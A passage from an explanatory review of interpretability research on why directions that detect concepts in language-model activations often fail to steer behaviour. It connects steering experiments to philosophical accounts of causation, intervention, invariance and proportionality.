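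The sign of the gap is more certain than its size. In the main sentiment test, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction in between was 27% to 56% better. But the probe was given up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 plus the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker gave the probe the steering prompt instead, the direction at λ = τ had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect, and the advantage of the directions in between disappeared in two of the three models. These effects are all changes in probabilities, which may not change the model's answer.

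### Do directions work in another model?

The difference between reading and writing also matters when researchers take a direction from one model and use it in another. Two models have activations of different lengths and with different coordinates, so Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between them on neutral texts. A steering direction is a change in an activation, so it goes through the map from model A to model B:

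δ(B) = M(A→B) δ(A)

A probe is a rule for computing a score. To use A's probe on B, one has to map B's activation back to A and compute the score there, which comes to the same thing as using this probe in B:

w(B) = M(B→A)ᵀ w(A)

Transferring a vector from model A to model B generally gives one vector for detecting a concept and a different one for steering.

Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own mean difference, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. This suggests that the models are more alike in how a concept appears in their activations than in how they use it.

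The evidence for this is weaker than for the result within models. The 12 comparisons involve only three models, and the two percentages measure different things. The maps also fit the texts about truthfulness and sentiment worse than neutral text, which may explain some of the loss in steering. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

### When the mean difference fails too

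Noise cancellation isn't the whole explanation. If it were, steering with the mean difference would solve the problem, but Galeone and colleagues found a case where this backfired. They asked Gemma 2-2B 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a probe could tell the two kinds apart perfectly, but the model still made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about fake things.

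Adding the mean difference between fake and real questions made the model refuse less often, when it should have made it refuse more often. Galeone and colleagues also found an SAE feature that was active on 88% of the fake names and none of the real ones. Amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change the number of refusals.

The model's output may hardly depend on the information the direction detects. For the Norlandia question, the activation in a late layer points to "Nor", the beginning of the name, as the next token. When the researchers removed the component along a detection direction, the probability of "Nor" barely changed. The mean difference also contains everything else that differs between the two groups of questions, and Galeone and colleagues think it mostly captured the structure of the prompts.

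Galeone and colleagues tried to express the gap between detection and control as an angle. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They built a refusal direction from the model's output matrix by contrasting words that often begin a refusal with words that often begin an answer. Its cosine was −0.06 with the mean difference and 0.12 with a detection direction built from other output words. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02.

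Galeone and colleagues found that a behavior can be easy to steer even when its detector has a low cosine with the direction that steers it. They tested the model's habit of wrapping JSON data in code-fence marks. A single direction from the output matrix distinguished JSON with the marks from JSON without them. Adding that direction removed the marks every time, while adding any of 100 random directions never did. Yet a detector built separately from activations was at nearly a right angle to the direction that worked. In a space with so many dimensions, many different directions can detect the same thing. Two of their detectors for fake entities were close to perfect but had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other.

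Galeone and colleagues also report a partial fix, in which they rotated the detection direction by 15° towards refusal. Steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. But the baseline was no steering, so these gains don't show that the rotation helped. In a preliminary test on 20 fake entities, every angle from 0° to 90° led to refusals in 80% to 90% of cases.

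In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied a subtler behavior called the realization effect. Behavioral economists have found that people take more risks after a loss on paper, such as a drop in the price of shares they still own, than after a loss they have settled. Walsh and Barkett computed a mean difference in Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts in which an outcome was either still open or settled. In layer 18, it separated new prompts of the two kinds.

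They then steered with this direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk. The median change in both was zero at all five strengths. The average wager rose slightly, by 12 francs at a strength of −50 and by 7 francs at +50. A direction that controlled risk-taking should have had opposite effects at opposite strengths.

This result is hard to interpret because the steering may have had little effect on the model at all. As a check, Walsh and Barkett had the model classify each outcome as open or settled. Steering in one direction raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to 20%, and steering in the other lowered it to 12%. Even without steering, the model classified only 52% of the prompts correctly. About a quarter of the wager prompts also dropped out of the comparison because the answers didn't have the required format. The models they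 tested did not reproduce the human pattern even without steering, so there may have been no realization effect for the direction to control.

A readable signal can also be an effect of whatever determines the behavior. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a model that runs its layers four times per token. On logic questions where the model had not stated an answer in its first 48 tokens of reasoning, a probe on those tokens predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written.

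Steering along directions from earlier probes on the same model did not improve its answers. Kirin compares the signals to a fuel gauge, where "pushing the needle did not fill the tank". The probe may partly detect how hard the question is, and changing the activations can't make a question easier. But difficulty can't be all it detects, because when the probe scored a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, it gave the correct one a higher score 74% of the time.

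Finally, adding a vector may be the wrong kind of change. The interpretability company Goodfire designed *manifold steering* for concepts that don't lie on a straight line in activation space, such as the days of the week, which form a cycle. The straight path between two points on a circle passes through the inside of the circle, where the model's normal activations may never occur.

### When the direction does other work as well

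A direction can fail to change behavior because the output hardly depends on the information, as in the Norlandia example, or because the output depends on the information in too many ways. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B can answer but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. Liu calls a wrong answer "overthinking" if at least six of ten attempts at the same question are correct.

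A probe distinguished overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy. This is a modest result, since always guessing "other" would score 66.7%, and the probe's accuracy averaged equally over the two groups was 62.3%. A different probe, which distinguished overthinking from correct answers, reached 81.5%.

Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model away from its mistakes, varying the direction, layer and strength, but none reliably raised accuracy on a test set of 1,273 questions. The same code worked for a refusal direction, so a bug is an unlikely explanation. In the conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, but more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

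Liu attributes the failure to entanglement. The direction that separates overthinking from correct answers overlaps by about 88% with a direction that separates wrong answers of all kinds from correct ones, so steering along it also disturbs the computation behind correct answers. Steering with the shared part alone lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average.

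Liu admits that another account fits equally well, in which the model needs this direction to reason correctly. Either way, the direction affects behavior, but not as one would expect from the name "overthinking".

Timing may also have mattered. Liu's main probe read the activation at the end of the model's answer. Probing at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, was 54.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the signal appears only while the model is making the mistake, so it can help flag unreliable answers but comes late for preventing them. Liu used a related probe to decide which answers to withhold, and the model's accuracy on the remaining 60% was 5.5 points higher.

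### Readable long before it is useful

Information can also become readable before a network learns to use it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested this on Pythia, whose developers published copies from many stages of training. Xun used six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages each. The tasks were simple questions with a designated answer.

After 1,000 training steps, probes could already read the relevant variable with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in models of every size. The models' own answer scores took far longer to reflect it. In the largest model, the AUROC of these scores started at 0.524, barely better than chance, and passed 0.9 only at the last stage, after 143,000 steps.

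Xun also steered each model along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random average. In four of the other five, all in the first 2,000 steps, steering towards the right answer made it less likely. The fifth effect was positive but had disappeared by the next stage. Chance alone would put about two of the 48 effects more than two standard deviations from the average.

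The data show that representations become readable early, but the steering effect never appeared, even at the end of training. The paper's title, which says that representations become readable "before they become causal", therefore implies a later step that the data don't show. Xun also preregistered two tests of when control begins, one across model sizes and one across training, and both were inconclusive.

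There are two further reasons for caution about the missing effect. Xun steered only with the probe's own direction, which Sadeghi and Becker found to be a poor choice, and not with the mean difference. The measurements were also coarse for large models. At the two largest model sizes, a random direction typically changed the answer score by about 0.03, while the largest effect of a probe direction in the whole study was 0.016. Xun replies that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested. This makes it less likely that the steering was too weak, but it does not rule out a wrong direction.

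### Can a direction steer without detecting?

There is also some evidence for the reverse case. A function vector is a steering vector for a task. A researcher makes one by showing the model examples of the task, such as countries followed by their capitals, and subtracting the average activation without examples from the average with them. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

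Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, made function vectors for 12 tasks in six models and expected steering to fail wherever the answer was unreadable. Nadaf tested readability with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an earlier layer's activation to score possible next tokens. A task counted as decodable if, at the best layer, the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of the examples, and as steerable if the function vector led to correct answers more than 10% of the time.

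| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | 58 | 3 |
| Not decodable | 10 | 1 |

In ten of the 72 cases, steering worked even though the logit lens could not recover the answer. The clearest case was naming capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering in layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the logit lens recovered it at most 5.6% of the time in any layer.

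The logit lens can only find information in the form that the output matrix uses, so Nadaf also trained a small nonlinear probe. Nadaf compared the probe with a copy trained on shuffled labels to check that it wasn't just learning which answers are common. The probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, and every method failed in the other five.

However, Nadaf steered with a function vector, which seems to carry something like an instruction to name the capital, but tried to decode the answer, "Paris", from activations on prompts without steering. A probe for the instruction might well succeed, because the function vector is the difference between activations on prompts with examples and prompts without. The study shows that people can control an answer they can't read in advance, but it doesn't show that the steering direction is a bad detector.

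In the two-number example, the direction (0, 1) is useless for detection, with an AUROC of 0.5, because the concept has no effect on h₂. But if the later layers compute h₁ + h₂, it steers exactly as well as the mean difference. The "hair" feature that Arad and colleagues found comes close to this in a real model, since it made the model write about hair without being most active on words about hair.

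A direction can therefore detect a concept without controlling behavior, or control behavior without detecting the concept, although the two properties often occur together, as they did in 58 of Nadaf's 72 cases. Detection depends on how activations vary from one text to the next, while control depends on what the later layers do with those activations.

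## What must an intervention show to support a causal claim?

Researchers have to change a feature to find out whether it controls behavior, but a change in the output is not enough to show that it does. Steering the hotel feature and Liu's "overthinking" direction had effects, but not the ones their names would predict. Philosophers of science have a theory of what conditions a manipulation must meet for its result to count as evidence of causation, and of what makes one true causal claim more useful than another.

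### Changing the cause to change the effect

When a barometer falls, a storm often follows, because low air pressure causes both. People can predict the storm from the barometer, but they can't prevent it by holding the needle up. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, uses this example to motivate interventionism, the view that a cause is something one could change to change its effect.

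According to Woodward's *Explanatory autonomy* (2018), X causes Y in background circumstances B if and only if some intervention that changed the value of X would also change the value of Y. The claim can be true even if nobody carries out the intervention. X and Y are variables, meaning anything with at least two possible values. For the hotel feature, X could be the feature's activity and Y how cheerful the review is.

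The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that separates observing a value from setting it:

P(storm | barometer = low) > P(storm)

P(storm | do(barometer = low)) = P(storm)

A probe provides evidence of the first kind, and steering is an attempt to get evidence of the second kind. The size of an effect is then a difference between two settings, with the circumstances B held fixed:

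effect = Y under do(X = x) − Y under do(X = x′)

The word "some" makes the definition easy to satisfy in a neural network. A large enough push in almost any direction will garble the text, so if Y is "what the model writes", nearly every direction is a cause of Y. Researchers therefore need to state Y precisely. The hotel feature, for example, causes repetition, but no one has found that it causes cheerfulness. Researchers also need to compare the effect with that of random directions, as Galeone and colleagues did when they removed code-fence marks.

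### Four conditions on an intervention

Not every deliberate change is an intervention in this sense. Suppose doctors give patients a useless drug, and the patients recover because they expect it to work. The doctors chose freely to give the drug, but their choice affected recovery through the patients' expectations, not through the drug.

Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*, rules out such cases with four conditions. For a change I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

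1. I alone determines the value of X, which no longer depends on its usual causes.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves all other causes of Y as they were, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

How well steering meets these conditions depends on what X is. Suppose first that X is just a number, the activation's score along the steering direction v, where v has length one. Steering with α = 2 raised this score from 3 to 5 in the two-number example. On a text with a score of −1, it would raise the score to 1. The score still depends on the text, so steering does not meet condition 1. To meet it, a researcher would have to set the score to a fixed value c:

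h′ = h + (c − v · h)v

Woodward's 1997 version of the condition is more lenient. It requires only that the change in X be entirely due to the intervention, and steering satisfies that. The difference between the two versions hardly matters if a researcher compares the same prompts with and without steering, but it does matter for claims about what happens "when the feature is at 5".

A researcher can easily meet condition 3 by steering with the same strength on every prompt. Steering only when a prompt already seemed cheerful would violate it, because the prompt's mood would then affect both the steering and the reply.

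Steering also meets conditions 2 and 4 as long as X is only the score along v. Adding αv leaves the activation unchanged in every direction at right angles to v, so any effect on the text must come from the change in the score, whereas few experiments in medicine or economics isolate the cause this well.

But people want to make a claim about positive sentiment, not about a score. Suppose that in the two-number example the model's sentiment direction is (1, 0) and its formality direction is (0, 1). Steering with v = (0.8, 0.6) and α = 2 adds 1.6 to sentiment and 1.2 to formality. If formal reviews contain more polite phrases, a judge may rate the steered text as more cheerful even if the later layers don't use the sentiment direction. Philosophers call an intervention like this fat-handed because it changes other variables along with its target. In this case the vector affects the output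 by a route that bypasses the variable it was meant to test, as giving the drug did.

Steering with even a perfectly aimed vector can weaken other information in the activation, because most transformers rescale the residual stream to a roughly constant length before passing it to a layer. In the example, steering leaves the part of h at right angles to v at length 1 but increases the length of the whole activation from 3.16 to 5.10. After rescaling, that part shrinks from 0.32 to 0.20 of the total length. All the information it carries becomes 38% weaker, so the text might change because the topic became fainter rather than because the mood became stronger.

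The four conditions mention causes, so they can't define causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts this but does not consider it a vicious circle, because one can check whether a change to X meets them without already knowing whether X causes Y. One does need to know how the change works and what else affects Y. Doctors know that expectations affect recovery, so they give the control group a placebo, but nobody has a complete list of the concepts that a steering vector changes. A random-direction control shows the effect of disturbance alone, but a vector that combines sentiment with formality would easily pass it. A vector for formality alone would be a better control, but a researcher would first have to think of testing for formality.

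### Invariance: how far does the relation hold?

If a clean intervention on a feature makes one review more cheerful, on one prompt and at one strength, the feature meets the definition of a cause. A result this narrow is of little use to someone who wants to steer a model, but philosophers have proposed further criteria for comparing true causal claims.

A relation is invariant, or stable, if it continues to hold when other things change. Woodward uses the example of a plant's height:

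height = a₁ × fertilizer + a₂ × water + U

U stands for everything else that affects height. If the equation describes causes, adding one unit of fertilizer should raise the plant's height by a₁. This may be true for modest amounts of fertilizer, but not for enormous ones or if someone heats the plant to 1,000 °C. Invariance is therefore relative to a range of conditions and comes in degrees. People can use the equation within its range even if they don't know exactly where the range ends. Relations that hold over a wider range give deeper explanations.

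We can write a similar equation for steering:

cheerfulness = a × α + b

The constant b is how cheerful the text would be without steering. The equation is invariant to the extent that a stays the same at other steering strengths and on other prompts. If a is positive for hotel reviews and zero for emails, the claim "this feature makes text cheerful" is true only for hotel reviews.

To support a causal claim, a generalization must hold when someone changes the condition it mentions, not just when other things change. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" stays true whatever the weather, but putting a penny into the pocket does not turn it into a dime. A label that predicts a feature's activity on a million new texts may be stable only in this limited way, because nobody has changed the feature.

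Woodward also describes a kind of invariance in which we can change one coefficient without changing the others. Something that interferes with how plants use water should not change the effect of fertilizer. If steering towards cheerfulness also altered how strongly a prompt's topic affects the reply, the two influences would not be separate parts of the model. Woodward doesn't claim that all real systems have such parts, and Liu's finding that "overthinking" overlaps with the computation behind correct answers suggests that language models often lack them.

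Blanchard and colleagues (2018) argue that philosophers have used "stability" to cover two different virtues. A relation can hold in many circumstances, and a claim can specify which circumstances those are. A vector that works on 80% of prompts is more stable than one that works on 50%. But if nobody knows which 80%, a developer might prefer the second vector, provided the prompts it works on are accurately described.

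### Specificity: one effect, or fine control?

Bourrat (2019) points out in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* that philosophers use "specificity" in two senses. In the one-to-one sense, a cause is specific if it has one effect and few others. In the sense of fine-grained influence, a cause is specific if its different settings produce different values of the effect. A volume knob has more fine-grained influence on a radio than the power switch does.

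Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, propose a measure of fine-grained influence that comes from information theory. The uncertainty, or entropy, of an effect E with possible values of probability p is:

H(E) = −Σ p log₂ p

The specificity of a cause C is the amount by which setting C reduces this uncertainty:

I(C; E) = H(E) − H(E | C)

H(E | C) is the uncertainty about E that remains after someone sets C. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

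Suppose a researcher uses four steering strengths equally often, and the model's reviews are angry at the lowest strength, neutral at the next, then pleased, then delighted. Each outcome has a probability of ¼, and the strength determines the outcome completely, so H(E | C) = 0 and

I = −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits

Now suppose that the lowest strength gives an angry review and the three others all give the same pleased one. The feature works like a power switch:

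I = −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ = 0.81 bits

Griffiths and colleagues emphasize that specificity is well defined only when each setting of the cause has a probability. If the researcher used the lowest strength half the time, the same switch would carry 1 bit instead of 0.81. The number of bits therefore depends on how often each strength is used as well as on the feature, so researchers can compare two features only if they choose the strengths in the same way for both.

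It also matters that the researcher sets C rather than only observing it. Simoes (2024) warns that ordinary information measures can mislead when a third factor affects both quantities, and describes related measures for interpretable machine learning that account for causal structure. For example, when the model continues existing reviews, the hotel feature's activity probably carries a lot of information about how cheerful the continuation is, because both depend on the review. The causal measures are needed because the activity carries no such information when a researcher sets it.

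The number of bits doesn't measure side effects. A feature could carry 2 bits about cheerfulness and also switch the text into French. Bourrat found that attempts to measure specificity had mostly dealt with fine-grained influence, and proposed a separate measure for the one-to-one sense. To detect a feature's side effects, researchers also have to score the output on properties other than the one the feature is named for, such as language, topic and accuracy.

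A sentiment vector can have side effects for two reasons. It may be fat-handed and change formality along with sentiment, or it may change only sentiment, which in this model then affects several aspects of the text. The output could look exactly the same either way. If the vector is fat-handed, the experiment does not show that sentiment had any effect. In the other case, sentiment is a real cause that is hard to use without side effects.

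### Proportionality: the pigeon and the scarlet target

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck at targets of any shade of red and at no others. If the pigeon pecks at a scarlet target, it seems better to say that it pecked because the target was red than because the target was scarlet. In Yablo's view, a cause should be proportional to its effect: it should include what makes a difference and leave out irrelevant detail.

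Woodward considers the scarlet claim incomplete rather than false. Changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop the pecking, so scarlet meets the definition of a cause, but the claim omits that crimson would also have caused the pecking. On his account, a claim is false when it implies a dependence that does not exist.

A feature's name can be too narrow or too broad. If a direction makes any kind of text more positive, the name "praise for hotels" is too narrow because it omits most of what the direction does. If the direction only makes the model write "lovely" more often, the name "positive sentiment" is too broad because it implies effects that don't exist. Ronge and colleagues found a feature whose label, "references to coffee", was too narrow, since the feature also controlled the word "coffin".

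### Does proportionality pick the right level?

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality can't do what philosophers want it to do. The objection starts from Woodward's earlier formulation, in which each change in the cause should go with a change in the effect. If a variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan, and the pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, then every change in the variable goes with a change in pecking. Proportionality therefore gives no reason to prefer "red rather than not red" to "scarlet rather than cyan".

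We could also require the cause to cover every way the effect might come about. This would rule out the variable with scarlet and cyan, because it leaves out crimson and green. But the pigeon might also peck if somebody fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain with a current, so the best explanation would be that it pecked because it saw a red target, got food, felt a tickle or received a current. This is so abstract that it hardly explains the pecking. Franklin-Hall concludes that proportionality either fails to choose a level or chooses one that is far too high.

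Interpretability researchers often compare only two values of a variable. For example, they may compute a direction as the difference between a model's mean activations on cheerful and gloomy hotel reviews. Even if steering from one to the other works perfectly, the result can't show whether the direction stands for sentiment, satisfaction with hotels or a high star rating, because all three descriptions fit the two kinds of review equally well.

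In reply, Woodward accepts the cyan example and revises the criterion. Among true claims about the same effect, people should prefer the one that represents more of what the effect depends on, without implying dependences that don't exist. "Red" is therefore preferable to "scarlet rather than cyan", because it also covers all the other colors.

Woodward objects that the overly abstract explanation combines separate variables into one. An experimenter can tickle the pigeon whatever the color of the target, and a blindfold would block the effect of color but not the effect of tickling. The revised criterion therefore favors a description with a separate arrow for each cause, which includes these facts, over one that lumps the causes together. By the same reasoning, researchers should not treat the five coffee features in layer 18 of Llama as a single "coffee representation" if they can turn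 each one up or down separately and get different results.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends interventionism differently, by comparing the information in each explanation. The "red" explanation contains everything in the "scarlet rather than cyan" explanation and more. The lumped explanation does not have this advantage over "red". It leaves open whether the pigeon pecked because of the target or because of a tickle, so it does not imply that changing the target's color alone would have prevented the pecking. Blanchard therefore counts coverage as a virtue only when the alternatives it covers exclude one another, as different colors of the same target do. Tickling and feeding are not alternatives of this kind, because they can happen while the target is red.

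This stops proportionality from favoring the lumped explanation, but it doesn't yet favor "red". Blanchard adds a separate principle to do that, also called specificity but unrelated to the two senses above. An explanation is worse if it suggests changes that would have made no difference. The lumped explanation suggests that preventing a tickle might have prevented the pecking, even though nobody had tickled the pigeon.

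Blanchard's argument is about explaining single events, such as a model's refusal of one particular request. Blanchard thinks a list of all the causes is a perfectly good answer to the general question of why pigeons peck. Most claims about features are general, so Woodward's reply is more relevant to them. Woodward allows a long list of causes but distinguishes between them.

### When may one direction stand for a whole activation?

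Woodward's revised criterion permits abstract descriptions but doesn't require them. A list of every shade of every color, with a rule for which ones make the pigeon peck, would capture the dependence as fully as "red" does. Conditional irrelevance justifies using the simpler description. Once the target is red, changing which shade of red it is doesn't affect whether the pigeon pecks.

The information measure shows the same thing. Suppose an experimenter uses scarlet, crimson, cyan and green targets equally often:

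| Cause variable | Information about pecking |
|---|---|
| Exact shade (four values) | 1 bit |
| Red or not red | 1 bit |
| Scarlet or not scarlet | 0.31 bits |

"Red or not red" loses no information by ignoring the shade, while "scarlet or not scarlet" loses more than two thirds of it. The measure does not rank "red" above the exact shade, which agrees with Woodward's view that both are acceptable. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* (Gebharter, 2023) also builds on the work of Griffiths and colleagues to quantify proportionality.

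In a network, the full activation corresponds to the exact shade. It always carries at least as much information about the output as the score along one direction. A researcher may still describe the cause as that one score if changing the rest of the activation while holding the score fixed makes no difference to how cheerful the text is. Woodward treats complete irrelevance as a limiting case and allows for approximations. Researchers in causal abstraction use related formal tests to check whether a simple causal model fits a network.

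### Which criteria decide whether there is a cause?

The criteria do not all have the same job. Some bear on whether the feature is a cause at all, and others on how much a true causal claim is worth. For a feature called "positive sentiment", the questions are:

| Criterion | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Clean intervention | Did the change affect the text only through sentiment? | The experiment does not show that sentiment is a cause |
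| Difference to the effect | Does some clean change make the text more cheerful? | Sentiment is not a cause of cheerful text |
| Invariance | Does the effect hold on other prompts and at other strengths? | The claim holds only in a narrow range |
| One-to-one specificity | Does the rest of the text stay the same? | The cause has side effects |
| Fine-grained influence | Do different strengths give different degrees of cheerfulness? | The cause works only as a switch |
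| Proportionality | Does the name cover what makes a difference, and only that? | The name is too narrow or too broad |

The division is not perfectly sharp. A relation must be invariant under some interventions to be causal, so only invariance beyond that minimum is a matter of usefulness. A name that is too broad can also make a claim false, as with the direction that only promotes "lovely".

Philosophers also disagree about whether a causal claim must be proportional to be true. Christian List and Peter Menzies think it must. Woodward objects that proportionality, unlike truth, comes in degrees. He also considers a stricter definition of causation, under which every intervention that changes X from one given value to another must change Y in the same way. Under this definition, it is false that the pigeon pecks because the target is scarlet rather than not scarlet, since some targets that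 aren't scarlet are still red, and the pigeon would peck at those too. Woodward regards the stricter and looser definitions as different ways of making causal language more precise, each with its own advantages.

For features, the stricter definition is often closer to what people need. "Turning this feature up makes the model honest" sounds like a claim about every reasonable way of turning it up, but under the weaker definition it could be true even if the effect appeared for only one prompt at one strength. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by stating which strengths and prompts they mean.

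### The ladder of causation

Philosophers usually take the results of interventions as given and ask what follows from them. Joshi and colleagues begin with the evidence that interpretability researchers have and ask which claims it can support. They use Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs. For a model that sometimes refuses harmful requests, with activation h at some layer, the questions are:

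| Rung | Question | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | Is P(refusal \| h) different from P(refusal)? |
| Intervention | Does setting the activation to a value k change how often the model refuses? | Is P(refusal \| do(h = k)) different from P(refusal)? |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this particular request. Which activation would have made it refuse? | For which k would this request have led to refusal? |

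Evidence on one rung is not enough to support claims on the next. An accurate probe is not evidence of control, and a successful intervention on a set of prompts does not show what would have happened on one particular prompt. Joshi and colleagues add that even successful steering does not show that researchers have found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

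Joshi and colleagues find the same gap between evidence and claim for several common methods. A label's score is evidence of association, but people use it to claim that the feature corresponds to the concept, which the paper places on the counterfactual rung. Ablating a circuit, a group of components that work together, gives evidence on the intervention rung. This doesn't establish the common claim that the circuit is a key mediator of the behavior, because another circuit might have a similar effect.

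Woodward and Pearl use the word "counterfactual" differently. For Woodward, every causal claim is counterfactual because it is about what would happen under an intervention. On Pearl's ladder, the word refers only to claims about what would have happened in a particular case that in fact went differently.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims about the effect of changing the numbers in an activation. A researcher can run a model again on the same prompt, with the same random seed and one changed activation, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Joshi and colleagues themselves allow that a counterfactual result can hold for a single run of the model. It is much harder to establish what the model would have done if it had represented the request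 as harmful, because nobody knows exactly which change to the activation would amount to that.

### When does the evidence determine the answer?

Even when a researcher chooses the right rung, the evidence may fit several answers. Joshi and colleagues use three terms from statistics to describe this problem. An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the change in the refusal rate when a researcher sets h to k. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value for all the hypotheses in a class and different values for different classes, so the evidence fits only one answer.

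A small system of equations from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how evidence can fail to determine an answer. Apply it to the hotel feature, with T for how cheerful the prompt is, F for the feature's activity and R for how cheerful the model's continuation is. According to hypothesis A, the feature affects the continuation:

F = aT + U

R = bT + cF + V

U and V stand for all other influences. Substituting the equation for F into the equation for R gives hypothesis B:

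F = aT + U

R = dT + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V

The two hypotheses imply the same correlations between T, F and R, so probing cannot decide between them. If a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.5, then d = 1, and both hypotheses predict that the continuation becomes one point more cheerful when the prompt does. But if a researcher raises F by 1 and leaves T alone, R rises by 0.5 under hypothesis A and does not change under hypothesis B. Intervening on F therefore identifies the feature's effect, which observation cannot do.

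Steering along a direction v can identify the effect of v, but not whether v represents sentiment or something that always accompanies it. If every cheerful text in the experiment is also a recommendation, "sentiment" and "recommendation" belong to the same equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetic. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will not reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Texts that are cheerful without recommending anything, or that recommend something in a gloomy tone, would similarly separate sentiment from recommendation.

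Some methods come with mathematical guarantees. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of texts that differ in unknown concepts. Under certain assumptions, they provably recover the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. This guarantee depends on which concepts vary independently across the pairs. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them and recovers a mixture of the two.

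Some researchers prefer to judge a method by whether it achieves a measurable goal rather than by whether it correctly explains the model. This approach, called pragmatic interpretability, has some merit, since steering can induce refusal even if nobody can prove what the vector represents. Joshi and colleagues regard causal inference as a complement to it, because a good result on one test does not show when the method will work elsewhere. A developer who wants a model to refuse one well-defined kind of request can steer it and count the refusals. But if the developer expects the same vector to work against jailbreaks that nobody has tried yet, it matters whether the vector represents harmfulness or the wording of the test requests.

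## Does a steering effect hold across prompts and strengths?

A steering vector that works on average can still have the opposite of its intended effect on many individual prompts. Earlier papers mostly reported averages, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each prompt separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about an assistant's personality and attitudes. For each set, they computed a steering vector as the mean difference between activations on answers that show the target behavior and activations on answers that don't. They added this vector to a middle layer of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

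To measure how far the model leans towards the behavior, they subtracted one next-token score from another and fitted a straight line:

m = score of the matching answer − score of the other answer

m ≈ sα + m₀

The slope s is the steerability. If it is negative, adding the vector makes the behavior less likely, and Tan and colleagues call the prompt anti-steerable. Slopes varied widely within every behavior, and in several sets almost half of the prompts were anti-steerable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 36 sets with Llama 2. Steering had the wrong effect on about a third of all prompts, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

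A vector unrelated to the behavior would also go the wrong way about half the time, so a 50% rate is no evidence of control. These counts include tiny changes, though, and a change in scores doesn't always change the answer.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomized whether "A" or "B" stood for the behavior, yet some vectors worked better when the matching answer was "B" and others when it was "A". Suppose that a vector has a slope of 2 when the matching answer is "B" and −1 when it is "A". We can split this into a push c towards the behavior and a push b towards the letter "B":

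c + b = 2 and c − b = −1, so c = 0.5 and b = 1.5

The vector looks unreliable if we name it after the behavior, but most of its effect on every prompt is to make the model choose B. In the real data, the answer letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation in steering effect for some behaviors and little for others.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts mostly still worked, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but the effects were weaker on average. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both prompts. This is a problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

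Results can also fail to carry over to other models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other methods, including function vectors, on up to 36 models. Many models did not improve, and some got worse.

### Can activations predict which vectors will work?

To see why steering effects vary, Braun and colleagues examined the activations used to build the vectors. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals when the difference in activations between paired answers pointed in a similar direction from pair to pair, and when the activations for the two kinds of answers overlapped little along the vector.

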